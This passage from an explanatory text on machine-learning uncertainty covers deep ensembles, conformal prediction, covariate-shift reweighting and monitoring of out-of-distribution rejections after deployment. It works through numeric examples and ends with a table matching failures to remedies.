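Ilyas and colleagues train the detector to report an unknown object as unknown, while Wu and colleagues train it to ignore the object. Ignoring unknown objects is fine for a program that counts cars, but a self-driving car must detect that something is on the road.

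### Combining several models

The deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If one network gives "cat" 99% and another gives it 1%, the average is 50%, which tells the user that the prediction is doubtful. The average is also 50% if both networks give 50%. To separate the two cases, one can split the uncertainty, measured by entropy:

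entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The total uncertainty is 0.69 in both cases, measured in natural-log units. Disagreement accounts for 0.64 of it in the first case, which is a sign of ignorance. It accounts for none of it in the second, where the shared doubt suggests noise.

Ensembles help most when their members make different errors. If five classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 0.9%. If they are all wrong on the same inputs, the vote is still wrong on 10%, with the same confidence as its members.

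Members of an ensemble often make the same errors because they usually share training data. If every starfish in the data is in blue water, each network can learn to rely on the blue. Five straight lines fitted to samples from the same curve will all miss it at x = 10. In the six-point example, logistic models with any midpoint between 3 and 7 all return B at x = 100 with near-certainty. Training members on data from different sources, such as different cameras or hospitals, makes them more likely to disagree. An ensemble of five networks also takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

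More data can make disagreement less useful for detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a related method, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a network's last layer. As the number of training examples grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. They argue that unlimited data would eliminate uncertainty about the weights, although OOD inputs would still exist. This assumes that the data determine the model completely. In Young's example, all the data are at 0 and the model must predict at 1, so no amount of data would determine the model, and ensemble members could keep disagreeing at 1.

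### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own confidence with limits taken from its errors on held-out data. For a house-price model and 95% intervals, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 sales that played no part in training.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each of them.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as the limit, say $40,000.
4. For each new house, return the predicted price plus or minus $40,000.

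If the new house is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks when added to the list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With n held-out examples, the limit is the error with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. The 95% chance holds even for a bad model, because its larger errors make the intervals wider.

For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If the limit is 0.97, the method returns every label whose assigned probability is at least 3%. An output such as "dog or cat" shows the user that the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

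The 95% coverage is an average over many sets of held-out data. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 99 sales and about 0.7 for sets of 999. It is also an average over all inputs, so coverage may be poor for a rare group. Computing a separate limit for each group fixes this if each group has enough examples.

Lee and colleagues set separate limits for boxes of different sizes. In a made-up example, using one limit for all sizes gave an AUROC of 71% and detected no OOD objects among the large boxes. Using separate limits raised the AUROC to 92%.

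The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Lee and colleagues note that detections from the same image depend on each other, and that training images may not be exchangeable with new ones.

OOD inputs break the assumption because their errors can be larger than all 99 others. This is why the conformal intervals that Lawal and colleagues tested did so much worse outside the training conditions. The confident error also remains when a fox is labelled "dog" with 98% confidence, because it gets the single label "dog". Conformal limits on an OOD score are more robust because they can guarantee that the detector rejects no more than 5% of ordinary inputs, whatever OOD inputs arrive. They do not guarantee how many OOD inputs the detector catches.

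Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair the intervals when only the mix of inputs has changed. They weight each held-out error by how common such inputs are now relative to before. Suppose 80% of the held-out examples come from summer and 20% from winter, but new inputs are split evenly. Summer errors get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and winter errors 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The limit is then the weighted 95th percentile of the errors. Weighting makes this limit less precise, since 99 examples with these weights are worth about 63 equally weighted ones.

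The new input also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, the interval becomes infinitely wide, which is a form of abstention. Reweighting requires the ratio of new to old frequencies, which users usually have to estimate. Reweighting cannot help if the relation between input and outcome has changed, or if the input belongs to a new class.

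### Monitoring after deployment

Inputs and relations change after launch, so the settings need regular checks. The cheapest signal is the share of inputs that the OOD detector rejects, because it requires no correct labels. The detector in the earlier example rejects 5% of ordinary inputs and 80% of OOD ones. If a share q of the inputs is OOD, it rejects

0.05 + 0.75q

of them in total. With 10,000 inputs a day, it normally rejects about 575. A day with 875 rejections suggests that the OOD share has risen from 1% to 5%. If the new inputs are of a kind that the detector misses, however, the count will not rise.

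Detecting those errors, or a change in the relation between inputs and labels, requires correct labels. A reviewer can check 50 randomly chosen confident outputs each week and raise an alarm if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this gives a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rises to 10%, the chance of an alarm in a given week is 89%. For loans, the correct label may not be known for years, so a lender has to watch earlier signs, such as first missed payments.

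Once monitoring has found a specific error, a small amount of data may be enough to correct it. Wu and colleagues found that detectors trained on street scenes often labelled horses as pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 100 horse pictures reduced these errors from over 1,000 to about 300 on the remaining 900 or so pictures. In a second test, fine-tuning on 64 pictures removed more than 60% of the false detections, and 200 pictures removed over 80%. Adding more pictures after that brought little improvement.

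Fine-tuning changes the model's scores, so the temperature, the detector's cut-off and the conformal limits have to be recomputed. The old tests also need repeating, in case the correction for horses has made the model worse at finding people.

### Matching remedies to failures

| Failure | Remedy to try first | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities too high on familiar inputs | Temperature scaling, then a threshold based on costs | Needs labelled held-out data and loses some right answers |
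| Input far from all the data | Distance limit, or an extra class that wins far away | Also rejects correct extrapolations |
| New class that resembles a known one | Training on similar outliers, or adding the new class | Covers only the kinds of outlier that someone foresaw |
| Reliance on a shortcut, such as blue water for starfish | Training examples that separate the cue from the class | Someone has to guess the cue; an ensemble may share the error |
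| Intervals too narrow for one group | Separate conformal limits for each group | Needs enough examples from every group |
| Changed mix of familiar inputs | Reweighted conformal limits | Needs an estimate of the new mix |
| Regressor used beyond its range | Abstention, or new data from that range | Gives no answer where users may want one most |
| Changed relation between input and outcome | Regular checks against correct outcomes; for recursive least squares, a forgetting factor below 1 | Delay before detection, and noisier estimates |
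| Bandit that has abandoned a good action | Continued exploration | Some reward lost in every period |
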